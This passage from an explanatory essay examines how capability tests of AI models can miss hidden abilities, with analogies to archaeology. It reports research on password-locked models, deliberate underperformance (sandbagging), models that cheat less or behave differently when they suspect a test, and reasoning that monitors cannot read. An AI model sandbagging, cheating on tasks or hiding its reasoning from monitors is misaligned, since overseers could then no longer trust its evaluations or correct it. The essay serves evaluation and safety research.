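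McFadyen and colleagues chose simple techniques that work for any model, and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out. Even if performance didn't rise with more tokens, that would only show that extra tokens don't help with that scaffold and those tools.

### Testing the testers with a hidden ability

All these comparisons show that one method drew out more of a model's ability than another, but not whether the better method drew out all of it. Researchers can study a naturally occurring failure of elicitation only if someone eventually notices it.

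Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in the models they tested, much as someone might bury potsherds in a field to find out how many a survey team misses. They fine-tuned each model on two sets of examples: prompts containing a password, paired with the best answers they could get, and prompts without it, paired with answers from a much weaker model. The resulting *password-locked* model performs well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise performs like the weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password, and compared the result to the model's score when given the password.

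Researchers locked small models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) so that they performed weakly at writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Ordinary prompting got only the weak performance, but fine-tuning worked much better. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

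When the researchers trained a model on demonstrations from one locked subject, it usually recovered its ability in the others too, even if each had a different password. Demonstrations from a subject that they had never locked were much less effective.

Fine-tuning did not always recover everything:

- Demonstrations from a mediocre model raised the score above that model's own level, but often left it far below what the password unlocked, however many demonstrations the researchers used.
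- On explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap. The hidden ability had come from a different kind of training, and the model probably couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.
- Small models that the researchers had trained from the start to be locked needed two to four times as many examples as models they had locked afterwards. These eventually unlocked too.

Mediocre demonstrations are a practical concern. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude when it tested whether Claude 3 could help with weapons and hacking. They think this weakens the conclusions from those tests.

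Testers who have no good demonstrations can try reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability on both code tasks. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to learn from. When the researchers locked a model to output random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

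Later work has mostly supported these findings. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues locked some models more firmly. Careful prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic then used a model about ten times the size of Greenblatt's, and I discuss their results below.

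Password locks are a simple kind of concealment, and a naturally hidden ability might be harder to reach. The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so it can't show what a model might do with new tools or long additional training. The largest gap is on the hardest tasks, because fine-tuning needs a correct demonstration and reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success. If a model has failed 300 times on a task that no human has solved, testers have no demonstration or success to train it on.

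### When the model holds back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the risk with Volkswagen hiding its diesel cars' high emissions from inspectors. A dishonest developer could train a model to hide an ability, or a model could come to do so in pursuit of its own aim. A developer could also hide an ability by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous one and only suppressing it.

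In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while still doing well on general questions. This showed that models could underperform selectively when asked, but not that any model would do so unasked. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report by the law firm CMS, reports that at the end of 2025 models could sometimes sandbag (deliberately underperform) when prompted, but there was not yet evidence of their doing so spontaneously.

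*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to test whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Two sandbagged unless given a password, which had to raise each model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three were honest, although the red team could give them odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers, and had a weaker model that it knew to be honest for comparison.

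In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model honest would have got three right. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, so it accused a larger share of the honest models than of the sandbaggers.

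In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. One blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. But the result shows that competent people can do worse than guessing with several weeks' worth of working hours.

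The probes worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But they also raised false alarms, and the blue team had trouble telling when to trust them.

Fine-tuning gave the most useful result. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But a tester who wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution for now.

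The demonstration had to come from the test on which the model was sandbagging. Training on other tests didn't reliably remove the underperformance, and neither did training the model not to refuse. To check for a dangerous ability this way, somebody has to write a correct example of the dangerous task, or something very close to it. The contest also used only questions with clear correct answers, and sandbagging may be harder to find on open-ended work.

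In one respect, sandbagging may have been harder to detect in the contest than it would be in real life, because the red team trained its models to underperform and the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A current model that decided to sandbag might well reveal this in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such text.

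### Does a model that suspects a test underperform?

A model can deliberately do worse on tests than in ordinary use only if it can tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model may say in its reasoning that it thinks it is being tested, or the awareness may show up only in its internal activity.

Evaluation awareness has become very common. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users, rather than what it can do. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

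A model's awareness of being tested is hard to measure. Asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test may plant the idea, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Figures from different methods also measure different things. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. In its automated behaviour tests, it found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

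The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 underperformed. A learner driver knows that the examiner is watching, and usually drives as well as possible. Besides knowing about the test, a model would need a reason to sandbag and would have to act on it. Most capability tests aren't disguised. A capture-the-flag challenge, for example, looks like a contest, and a model that recognises one may try to win.

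Nearly universal test awareness is also weak evidence of which models are sandbagging. Suppose a sandbagging model would show test awareness 99% of the time and an honest model 96% of the time. Observing it would then favour sandbagging by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

Awareness of being tested does not push behaviour in a consistent direction either. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes two opposite findings. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capture-the-flag exercise, apparently because it saw those actions as the solution.

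Experimenters can find out whether a model's awareness of being tested matters by changing that awareness and measuring the effect on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model had a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

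That is a large effect, but it comes from one task and a couple of days' research, and peralice tried only the added line that had been the most telling change in earlier work. The experiment also measured cheating rather than ability. To study ability the same way, testers could give a model the same hacking tasks with and without signs of a test and compare its success rates. If the rates matched, the model's awareness of being tested would be much less of a worry for that kind of test.

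Developers don't always report such comparisons. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the published material on Mythos 5.2 leaves it unclear how often the model was aware of a test, and gives little idea of how this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The missing information about behaviour is the more serious omission, because a model that suspects a test in 96% of cases but behaves the same either way is less of a problem for testers than one that does so in 20% of cases and changes its behaviour completely.

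Models' awareness of being tested has already weakened some of the evidence from alignment tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this awareness could undermine evaluations, especially those that look for deception. When Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it found no serious misbehaviour. But the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo did not think its results could provide much evidence about the model's alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

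Concluding that models don't sandbag spontaneously because nobody has found them doing it is also an inference from absence, and its strength depends on how likely researchers would have been to notice. Taylor and colleagues' contest suggests that researchers could easily miss a model that underperforms without reasoning about it in writing. They would be more likely to catch a model that plans its underperformance where they can read it, but this may be getting harder. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

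## Does the archaeological point carry over to AI models?

The archaeological point mostly carries over to AI models. A model's failure on a test can be weak evidence that it lacks a capability, for the same reasons that an empty trench can be weak evidence that no ritual took place, and the same formula can be used to measure how weak. The main difference is that testers can strengthen their evidence by giving the model better tools and more time, while archaeologists can't make it more likely that a ritual 800,000 years ago left a trace. However, a model may hide its abilities from testers, a problem archaeologists don't have with hominins.

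### The same formula for a failed test

The likelihood ratio for an empty excavation was (1 − αq) / (1 − αp). To use it for an AI test, we have to redefine α, p and q.

| | Excavation | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that people who lived at a site left a lasting trace | Chance that a model with the ability succeeds at least once, given the tasks, tools and effort |
| α | Chance that searchers find a trace if there is one | Chance that the scoring records a success |
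| q | Chance of a stray trace at an uninhabited site | Chance that a model without the ability succeeds anyway, for instance through leaked answers or cheating |

Here p describes the whole test, not the success rate on a single attempt.

Suppose the scoring records 95% of successes, and a model without the ability has a 5% chance of succeeding anyway. If the testers worked hard on the set-up and p is 0.9, complete failure is about 6.6 times as likely for a model without the ability as for a model with it. If p is only 0.3, the ratio is about 1.3. If the odds were even before testing, the chance that the model has the ability is still 13% after the good test and 43% after the poor one.

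Better scoring would hardly help the poor test, since its ratio rises only to about 1.4 even with α at 1. More attempts won't help either if the set-up hides the ability every time.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the failure may come from an unlucky output, an ambiguous question or software that misreads the answer. The first two causes lower p and the third lowers α. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, mention a real case of misread answers. GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, but other researchers found that it had only started formatting its code in a way the scoring method couldn't handle.

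Leaked answers raise q, the chance that a model without the ability succeeds. If they raised q to one half, a success on the good test would favour the ability by a ratio of only 1.8, but a failure would still count against it by a ratio of 3.6. Similarly, a student who fails an exam after seeing the answers probably doesn't know the subject.

Kaur has published a similar formula, based on how often a procedure gets a harmful response from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. These rates correspond to αp and αq. Keeping p and α separate lets testers see whether to work on the set-up or the scoring.

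### What carries over

In both fields, traces depend on factors other than capacity. Early Christians believed in an afterlife, but their tombs often contain no grave goods. Stibbard-Hawkes suggests that the foragers he studied may own few things because they often move camp, a reason unrelated to their mental capacity. Likewise, a model may fail a hacking task because nobody gave it a debugger.

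Pain's *What Can the Lithic Record Tell Us* distinguishes two inferences that archaeologists draw from stone tools. In a minimal-capacity inference, they work out what mental abilities someone needed to make a particular tool. In a cognitive-transition inference, they conclude from a change in the complexity of technology that minds changed too. The second is riskier because people can invent or learn a new technique without any change in their brains, which makes it hard to tell from tools when an ability first appeared.

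It is easy to make the same mistake about a jump in AI scores. A model that breaks into a network has at least the abilities the break-in required, but models may have had those abilities before the year their scores went up. In Project Naptime, for example, scores jumped because of better tools and repeated attempts.

More of the same biased sample adds little evidence in either field. Kaur describes a possible AI equivalent of 30 empty caves where a single process destroyed the hearths. Suppose a model detects that it is being tested and follows one policy in response, such as giving weak answers to everything. That policy would then shape its results on a coding test, a quiz and a long interview. However different these tests look, together they could reveal no more about the model's ability than the policy allows.

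Testers also face the problem behind "Clovis first", where many empty sites did not show that the whole continent was empty. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions from users of AI chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Unless we assume some connection between the test prompts and real use, a clean test result puts no upper limit on how often the model does harm in real use.

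Most of those users were not attackers, though, and the benchmark prompts might closely resemble real attacks. As far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can check. Kaur thinks building one matters more than making the existing benchmarks bigger.

### What testers can do that archaeologists can't

No archaeologist can hand a band of *Homo erectus* some string and come back a year later to see whether they have made beads. AI testers can do the equivalent in an afternoon. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) sets out a method for models that work with images as well as text. The researchers identify what a task depends on, such as the answers to earlier steps, and measure the model's success under three conditions:

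- The model works without help.
- The researchers supply correct answers to the earlier steps.
- They supply wrong ones.

If the model fails without help but succeeds when given the correct answers to the earlier steps, then those steps caused the failure. The same approach would have helped with Cooling Tower, where Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Testers could start the model in the industrial section and see what it does there.

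Archaeologists do run experiments, but on living people. In 1947 Thor Heyerdahl sailed the raft Kon-Tiki from Peru to Polynesia, which proved that the voyage was possible but not that anyone had made it in ancient times. AI testers can experiment on the model they want to know about. They can also make identical copies of it, so if one copy succeeds at a task, they know that all the copies are capable of it. Two bands of hominins, by contrast, may have known how to do different things.

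Testers can also run a positive control by giving the same test to a model known to have the ability. If the test detects the ability in 17 of 20 such models, αp is probably near 0.85. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Kaur argues that without that figure, nobody can judge how strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks the ability.

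A few controls leave a test's detection rate uncertain. Even if the test detects the ability in all ten reference models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%. At that rate, and with the same 5% chance of a false success as before, a failure would be 3.7 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it.

Stibbard-Hawkes's study of forager groups is archaeology's closest equivalent to a positive control, because these groups certainly have rituals. But the study covered only three groups, which differed a good deal, and nobody knows which of them *Homo erectus* resembled, if any. An AI tester can choose a much closer match to the model being tested, such as the same model after further training on the dangerous task.

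The foragers are the better control in one respect. Anthropologists have watched Hadza rituals, so they don't need to find beads to know that the rituals exist. Testers usually know that a model has an ability because it succeeded on a similar test. If they measure a test's detection rate only on such models, the rate will be too high for a model whose ability is hard to bring out, just as archaeologists would overestimate how often they detect art if they checked only peoples with famous cave paintings. Password-locked models avoid this problem because the researchers hid the ability themselves and so know it is there.

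### Where AI is the harder case

*Homo erectus* did not know that anyone would later look for evidence of its behaviour, but an AI model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Kaur points out that this can make a positive control misleading, because the reference model may do its best while the model under test does not.

If a model with the ability had an even chance of deliberately failing every task, the true ratio for the good test would be about 1.7 rather than 6.6. The testers could not tell this from their figures, because they would see the same transcripts and control results either way.

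The other difficulty is that a model's abilities can change after it is tested. New finds can change what we believe about *Homo erectus*, but not what it was able to do. A model that fails a test in March may have better software around it by December. If its developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produced), strangers can also train it further, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. A claim about a model's abilities may therefore have to hold for tools that nobody has built yet.

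### What does it mean to say that a model "can" do something?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses an example from infancy to explain a distinction introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a creature or system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop things only because they can't control their hands well.

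*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone can always blame a failure on the test. Firestone also gives an example of researchers removing such an excuse. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their throats can't produce speech. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. A better teaching method might still have helped, but the failure could no longer be blamed on his throat.

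Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that researchers had trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine did little or no better than guessing. On one such problem, people need six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Firestone checks whether something other than inability could explain the failure. The networks could choose between the same two answers as people, and they did well on similar puzzles, such as whether one shape was inside another. The task didn't obviously favour humans, since even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. These checks make the result much better evidence of inability than the low scores alone, although it covers only networks of that design.

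Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do something, roughly, if under some conditions it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". The conditions include the prompt, the way the software picks each word and, usually, the scaffold. A model is "trying" if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, and this doesn't require any inner effort.

They suggest changing the question to find out whether a model was trying. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 whatever the question will still answer 57 when the numbers change. Testers should throw away the outputs that weren't attempts and judge the model on the rest, so that refusals don't count as failures and memorised answers or lucky guesses don't count as successes.

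This works less well against a model that is deliberately failing. Suppose it adds the numbers correctly and then always adds one. It would answer 58 for 23 plus 34 and 59 for 24 plus 34, and rewording either question wouldn't change its answer. It would pass the check as an honest attempt at addition and then fail the test. A tester who noticed the pattern would find a better explanation, but a subtler pattern would be harder to notice. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always show what a model was trying to do, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

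By their definition, a model can do a task if it succeeds under at least one suitable set of conditions, so it lacks the capability only if no such conditions exist. Testers can never try every combination of prompts and tools, so every negative finding rests on a sample from a very large number of possibilities, just as every dig samples only part of a continent.

The size of that space depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin count ordinary scaffolding as part of the conditions, but they think very complex scaffolding is better seen as creating a new model. So if somebody builds an elaborate system around an old model and that system breaks into banks, a developer could say that the old model never had the ability. That might be philosophically correct, but the harm would be the same. A claim of inability is useful for safety only if it covers the systems that people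 are likely to build.

Other definitions make absence easier to establish. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score across a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's chance of success within a computing budget. Tasks below one threshold count as practically impossible and tasks above a higher one count as reliably solved, with a region in between.

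A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network is unreliable, and its average score might be too low to count as a capability. Yet an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would probably get in. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability depend on the ability. They say that for some harmful abilities, we may be worried if there is any situation in which the model displays them.

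### Different defaults and different costs

A developer who releases a model because tests found "no evidence" of a dangerous ability uses the same default as the "primitive null" that Stibbard-Hawkes criticises. But the consequences of being wrong are very different in the two fields.

Archaeologists who wrongly deny that a species had ritual mislead their colleagues and the public. Stibbard-Hawkes notes that popular books such as Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* present a recent origin of language as settled, though researchers still disagree about it. Later finds can correct such mistakes, as they have with Neanderthals. But wrongly concluding that a model can't help someone make a weapon could kill people before anyone corrects the mistake. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous also does harm, because it delays something useful.

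Kaur gives a rule for how strong the evidence of safety must be, given the harm each error would do. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety has to be at least the pre-test odds that the model is unsafe multiplied by how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.

An archaeologist who starts from even odds and thinks the two possible mistakes equally bad needs a ratio of only 1 to lean towards absence, so the good test's 6.6 would be more than enough. The regulator in Kaur's example starts from the same odds but considers wrongly ruling out danger 100 times as bad as the opposite mistake, and so needs a ratio of 100. Even if p were 1, the good test could reach only 19. If other evidence had already brought the odds of danger down to 1 to 20, the regulator would need a ratio of only 5, and the good test's 6.6 would be enough.

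## What would justify saying that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no test can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have seen a model's best performance, so a new tool or more training could always turn a failure into a success. One of their examples is Project Naptime, where better tools sharply raised a model's hacking scores. They add that models can learn during a task, so a model that narrowly fails every component of an attack in testing might pick up what it lacks during a real attack.

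Yet hardly anyone worries that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could plan a cyberattack, because it fails at far easier tasks. Failures can therefore sometimes be strong evidence of inability.

Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception for misuse. If the worry is what people might do with a model, testers only need to consider the abilities that those people could draw out of it. They can then test a claim something like "no criminal gang with $1 million could use this model to take over a hospital's network before the end of June". Testers can try to imitate such a gang, whereas to support the broader claim "this model cannot attack networks" they would have to imitate every tool that anyone will ever build. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle support the narrower kind of claim, but in 2024 they thought that existing tests very probably missed important threats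 or failed to draw out models' abilities.

### What the argument has to establish

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard form of an inability argument, and Goemans and colleagues worked it out in detail for hacking later that year. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list much the same premises as critics. They want regulators to make developers state and defend each premise, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Put simply, the argument needs five premises:

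1. The testers know the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Each of those ways requires the model to be able to do certain safer or simpler tasks.
3. The model fails those tasks even when the testers work as hard to get results as a real attacker would.
4. The model is not holding back.
5. All of this will stay true for as long as the model is in use.

The argument works only if all five claims are true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. To be 95% sure of the whole set, a developer would have to be about 99% sure of each claim. The 59% is the chance that this argument for the model's safety is sound. The chance that the model is safe could be higher, because a model can be harmless even when one of the claims is false. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later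 versions could attach probabilities.

### Have the testers thought of every attack?

Goemans and colleagues begin with the attacks that demand the least skill. They reason that if a model can't help a beginner with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Developers can support their choice of attacks with published research and outside experts. They may also need help from national cybersecurity authorities, because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

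This reasoning assumes that the same attacks are easy for models and people. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify biological threats that human experts miss. Such a model could be dangerous even if it did badly on everything a beginner finds easy.

Developers can't test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel cyberattacks Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for them after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and being able to take the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that the harm might come faster than the developer could respond, and that a developer has strong incentives not to shut down its product. These precautions limit the damage if the safety case is wrong, but they are not evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

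Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims in its case about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of them is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Because the report states this as a separate claim, a reviewer can challenge it directly.

### Why failing an easy step can tell more than failing the whole attack

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could take over a well-defended network. They could have it attempt a full simulated attack, or they could check whether it can spot an obvious flaw in a short program, which any competent attacker could do. The figures in the table are invented but plausible.

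| | Full simulated attack | Easy necessary step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with the ability fails | 70% | 2% |
| Chance that a model without the ability fails | 100% | 40% |
| Ratio in favour of inability after a failure | 1.4 | 20 |
| Ratio in favour of ability after a success | no limit | 1.6 |

Completing the full attack is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing it is weak evidence that the model isn't, because a capable model can fail a long task for many reasons. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't recover from a mistake would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. The easy step is a better test for ruling out the ability. A model that can't do it almost certainly can't do the whole attack, though a pass means little because many harmless models will also pass.

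All this depends on the step being necessary. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart point out that if there is an unexpected route to the same harm, the test is worthless as an argument for safety. For example, Clymer and colleagues mention a proxy task for whether a model could make money and spread across the internet: opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. But a model that couldn't open the account might steal cryptocurrency instead. Barnett and Thiergart think the claim that a step is necessary is hardest to justify when a model acts on its own, because it may not go about the task as a person would.

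A developer also needs to know how far the model is from being dangerous, which Clymer and colleagues call the margin of safety. They recommend measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored zero on the Elite hacking challenges, but between the two models the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the Easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the Hard ones. The Elite results alone would not have shown that the margin was shrinking quickly.

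Those scores also rule out this argument for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, since the model does not fail the easy steps. Clymer and colleagues expected this. They thought inability arguments could be very strong for weak models but gave them the lowest rating for powerful ones, reasoning that a system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

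### A test attacker at least as good as the real one

Barnett and Thiergart would be right that nobody can show elicitation is adequate if that meant reaching a model's true limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead proposes using a *bounding adversary*, a test attacker at least as capable as the real ones testers are worried about, because testers can't examine every possible attacker. If the bounding adversary can't cause harm with the model, weaker attackers shouldn't be able to either.

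Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. People can sensibly debate such a comparison because it is mostly about staff, skills and hours.

A red team must be compared with all the attackers together rather than with a typical one. Suppose a red team has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous way to use a model, while each of 1,000 amateurs working independently has only a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one amateur succeeds is about 63%, so the red team is not a bounding adversary even though it is far better than any single amateur.

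Testers can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. Attackers can gain the same advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

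States are also the hardest attackers to match, partly because their level of skill is secret. Goemans and colleagues note that a state might have a private database of software flaws, and that training a model on it would get more out of the model than training on any data the testers have. Barnett and Thiergart offer the partial reassurance that a state with good hackers has little reason to struggle with a mediocre model, but they add that this stops being true once AI makes attacks much cheaper or allows new ones.

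How much effort testers should make depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the model no longer makes spurious errors and further work brings little gain. Ideally, testers would stop only when they know of no method likely to bring a large improvement. Someone may still discover a better method, so the developer should also set the danger threshold low enough to allow for some unexpected improvement.

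### Showing that the model did its best

Even testers who match the human attackers can still miss a dangerous ability if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging: it is incapable of it, the testers would notice, or they have trained the model in a way that prevents it.

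The argument that models are incapable of sandbagging was the easiest of these to defend when they wrote. Redwood Research likewise thought that models at the time could barely reason about deceiving a test. But by the end of 2025, models could sometimes sandbag when told to, and more recent ones very often suspect that they are being tested. The argument is also circular if the test is meant to measure the abilities that sandbagging requires, because a sandbagging model would fail that test too.

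Monitoring works while a model has to reason in text that people can read. Balesni and colleagues distinguish reasoning that is plainly visible, reasoning that the model disguises in its text, and reasoning that happens entirely in its internal activity. They thought disguised reasoning would be much harder to monitor than visible reasoning, and that no method available in 2024 could reliably catch internal reasoning.

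Training on good examples often recovers a hidden ability, but the examples have to suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve hard physics problems by writing a simulation. If its training examples all use equations, the model may switch to equations and do worse. Redwood Research points out that on one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to copy the experts might therefore hide some of its ability.

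Redwood Research also describes a dilemma for a model that sandbags. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, its results will look odd next to its other scores. If it underperforms on many, its developer will try to improve it and will probably train the underperformance away. This is reassuring for abilities such as programming, where people know roughly what to expect, but much less so for abilities such as fooling a detector that reads the model's internal activity, because nobody knows how good a given model should be at that.

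### How long does the conclusion last?

Even if all these premises are true on the day of the test, they may not stay true. Clymer and colleagues want a safety case to cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to make the case again, as companies in other industries renew safety certificates. Redwood Research suggests dividing a model's time in use into short periods and testing again whenever tools or training methods improve. That works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still withdraw it.

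AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, shows how quickly a broader conclusion can go out of date. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

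The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access. Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under these conditions, but they don't show how often it would succeed without the extra access or against active defenders.

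These are three different models, not one model that AISI learned to use better, so the finding about GPT-5.6 Sol still stands. But a company that had relied on that finding to conclude that AI could not break into its own equally secure network would have been wrong as soon as GPT-6 Astra existed, even if no one had tested it yet.

A claim about an attacker's budget can become outdated just as quickly. According to Constantin, the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, but cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The claim that an attack like this typically costs more than $200 would have been true for GPT-6 Astra but not for its successor.

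Long attacks magnify small improvements, which may partly explain why one model always fails and the next always succeeds. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover, would complete the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. If testers record only complete takeovers, they will see almost nothing until the model is already dangerous, so they should also record how far it gets.

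Developers hope for an earlier warning from precursor abilities, the simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can be sure the simpler skills will appear first, or early enough to leave time to respond. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing each time general ability rises by a set amount instead of waiting for a finished model, which would make a sudden jump easier to catch. An ability might still emerge abruptly between two tests.

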